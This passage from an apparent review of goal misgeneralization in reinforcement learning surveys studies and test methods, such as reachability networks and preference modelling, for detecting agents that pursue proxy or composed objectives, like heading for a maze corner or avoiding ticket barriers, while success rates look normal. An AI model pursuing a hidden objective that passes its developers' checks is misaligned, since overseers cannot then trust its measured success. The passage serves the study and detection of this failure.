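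The developer needs more answers when there are more hypotheses. If each answer rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten answers can single out one of 1,024. It is harder to ensure that the list includes the right goal and that the questions separate it from the others. In the railway example, showing someone pictures of the museum and the airport would identify the destination, but it wouldn't reveal whether the learner also avoids ticket barriers. The person would have to compare whole routes to find that out.

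Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to find the ambiguity. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner of a maze. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the fact that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this new reward.

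The method improved performance on random cheese positions in seven settings, which differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be during training. In three others, it only matched ordinary training, including the setting in which the cheese was always in exactly the same place. There, the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but the agent returned to training on mazes where both goals required the same route, so even a perfect reward could not have distinguished them. This suggests that correcting the reward labels on a fixed dataset will not help an offline learner if the dataset has no situations in which the goals require different behaviour.

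An agent could also ask for help while it is acting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the right action. This method is better suited to a coin in an unfamiliar place than to stitched behaviour, because every state and action on an unwanted stitched route may be familiar, with only the whole route being new.

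### Rejecting targets that nobody can reach

Some planners choose a series of intermediate targets and try to reach them. The targets usually come from a generative model, which sometimes produces impossible ones. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) added a network that estimates whether the agent can reach each target and rejects the unreachable ones.

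The test environment was a small game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster, and can't put either of them down. Some proposed targets are not possible states of the game, such as a picture with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up. In one set of experiments, about 3% of proposals were impossible and another 5% were out of reach. Even these low rates can cause serious problems in a long plan. If 8% of targets are bad and a plan uses five chosen at random, about a third of plans will contain at least one bad target.

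The network learns D(s, g), the number of steps from state s to target g, by a form of temporal-difference learning:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state. D is 0 once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the run ends without reaching it. The estimate keeps growing for a target the agent can never reach. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, so a planner can check whether the agent is likely to arrive within one step or within ten.

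Ordinary hindsight relabelling would train this network badly because it uses only targets that the agent reached. Zhao and colleagues took half of the targets from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's proposals. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* treats unreachable pairs as a problem for learning a policy, but this network needs them as examples of targets that are out of reach. With the network added, two planners followed fewer impossible plans and did better in unfamiliar versions of the game. A third agent, which learned values from imagined steps, also improved when the network blocked updates based on impossible steps.

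In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Zhao (2025) argues that rejecting such targets also reduces goal misgeneralization, because it makes a planner less likely to favour a problematic target. This holds when the problem is that the target is out of reach. But D measures only distance. If the harbour passenger's planner proposes the depot, the network will correctly estimate that it is a few stops away and accept it. It would also accept the room behind the unlocked staff door. The planner uses its reward estimates to judge whether a target is worth reaching, and this network doesn't correct them.

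Rejecting impossible targets could even make an unwanted goal easier to pursue, since the agent would waste less time on targets it can't reach. A developer therefore needs another way to check whether a target is acceptable, such as reviewing each action before it happens, which made skill-using agents safer. The network might work offline, because its learning rule can use old experience, but all the experiments used agents that could act and learn from the results.

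### Tests that record where the learner went

Researchers can test whether stitching works by holding out some pairings of state and goal from training, such as the harbour and the museum. To explain failures, they also need to record where the learner ends up and whether changing only the goal changes where it goes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers both training and testing. For the corner world, the researchers built 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, then mapped where each policy succeeded. Better training methods and a larger number of distinguishing levels produced policies that found the cheese in a larger share of positions.

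The researchers also scored each agent on the proxy goal, which they never used as a reward. When agents failed to find the cheese, they generally still reached the corner, so they were not simply lost. In the keys and chests task, the researchers counted how many keys the agent was carrying. No test level had more than three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was collecting keys it could not use.

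The table shows how the same approach could separate the outcomes in the railway example. It uses made-up results for 100 attempts to reach the museum from stations with no recorded trip there.

| Where the learner went | Success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to the museum, by the shortest route | 95% | Stitching worked |
| 5 to the museum, the rest to scattered stations | 5% | Failure |
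| 5 to the museum, 90 to the airport | 5% | Substituted goal |
| 95 to the museum, 90 of them by a slower route without barriers | 95% | Possibly a composed objective |

The case in the last row is the hardest to detect because it has the same success rate as successful stitching. Testers have to think of counting barriers to notice it.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers published since 2025 found no study that trained an offline learner to stitch and then checked whether it pursued an objective absent from every demonstration, though such a study may exist. Stitching research usually measures other things. For example, Lei and colleagues compared several learners in a maze by checking whether each learner's path reached the goal and stayed among recorded states. A learner with an unwanted preference for one recorded route over another would have passed both checks.

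The closest evidence comes from agents that learned online. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes that had never been goals.

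Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were left out, the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the time which object the agent reached more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. Each attempt used a new maze, so this accuracy means the agents had fairly consistent preferences across many layouts and starting points.

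Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage no longer rewarded either. By adding up a value for each colour and shape, a simple model predicted the agents' choices fairly well from their training history alone. Under this model, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross could strongly favour a blue cross, which was never its goal.

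This shows that training on separate goals can leave a coherent preference for combinations that nobody chose. It does not show that a stitching learner can form a composed objective, because the agents did not learn from recordings or join fragments, and their preference for blue things and crosses follows fairly directly from what they had been rewarded for. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training sequence and used a single type of network, which responded more to shape than to colour.

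Their method would still suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train an offline learner on railway trips that each pass at least one ticket barrier, with a reward that ignores barriers. They would then test whether the learner took slower routes to avoid barriers on unrecorded journeys. They would also compare it with a simple program that always takes the shortest recorded connections.

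To avoid guessing the objective beforehand, researchers could describe every route by many features, such as length, barriers and crowding. They would fit scores to the learner's choices on some journeys and use them to predict its choices on the others. If a feature that the reward ignores improved those predictions, they would check whether any single demonstrator had already favoured it. This method would detect only objectives that the chosen features can express.
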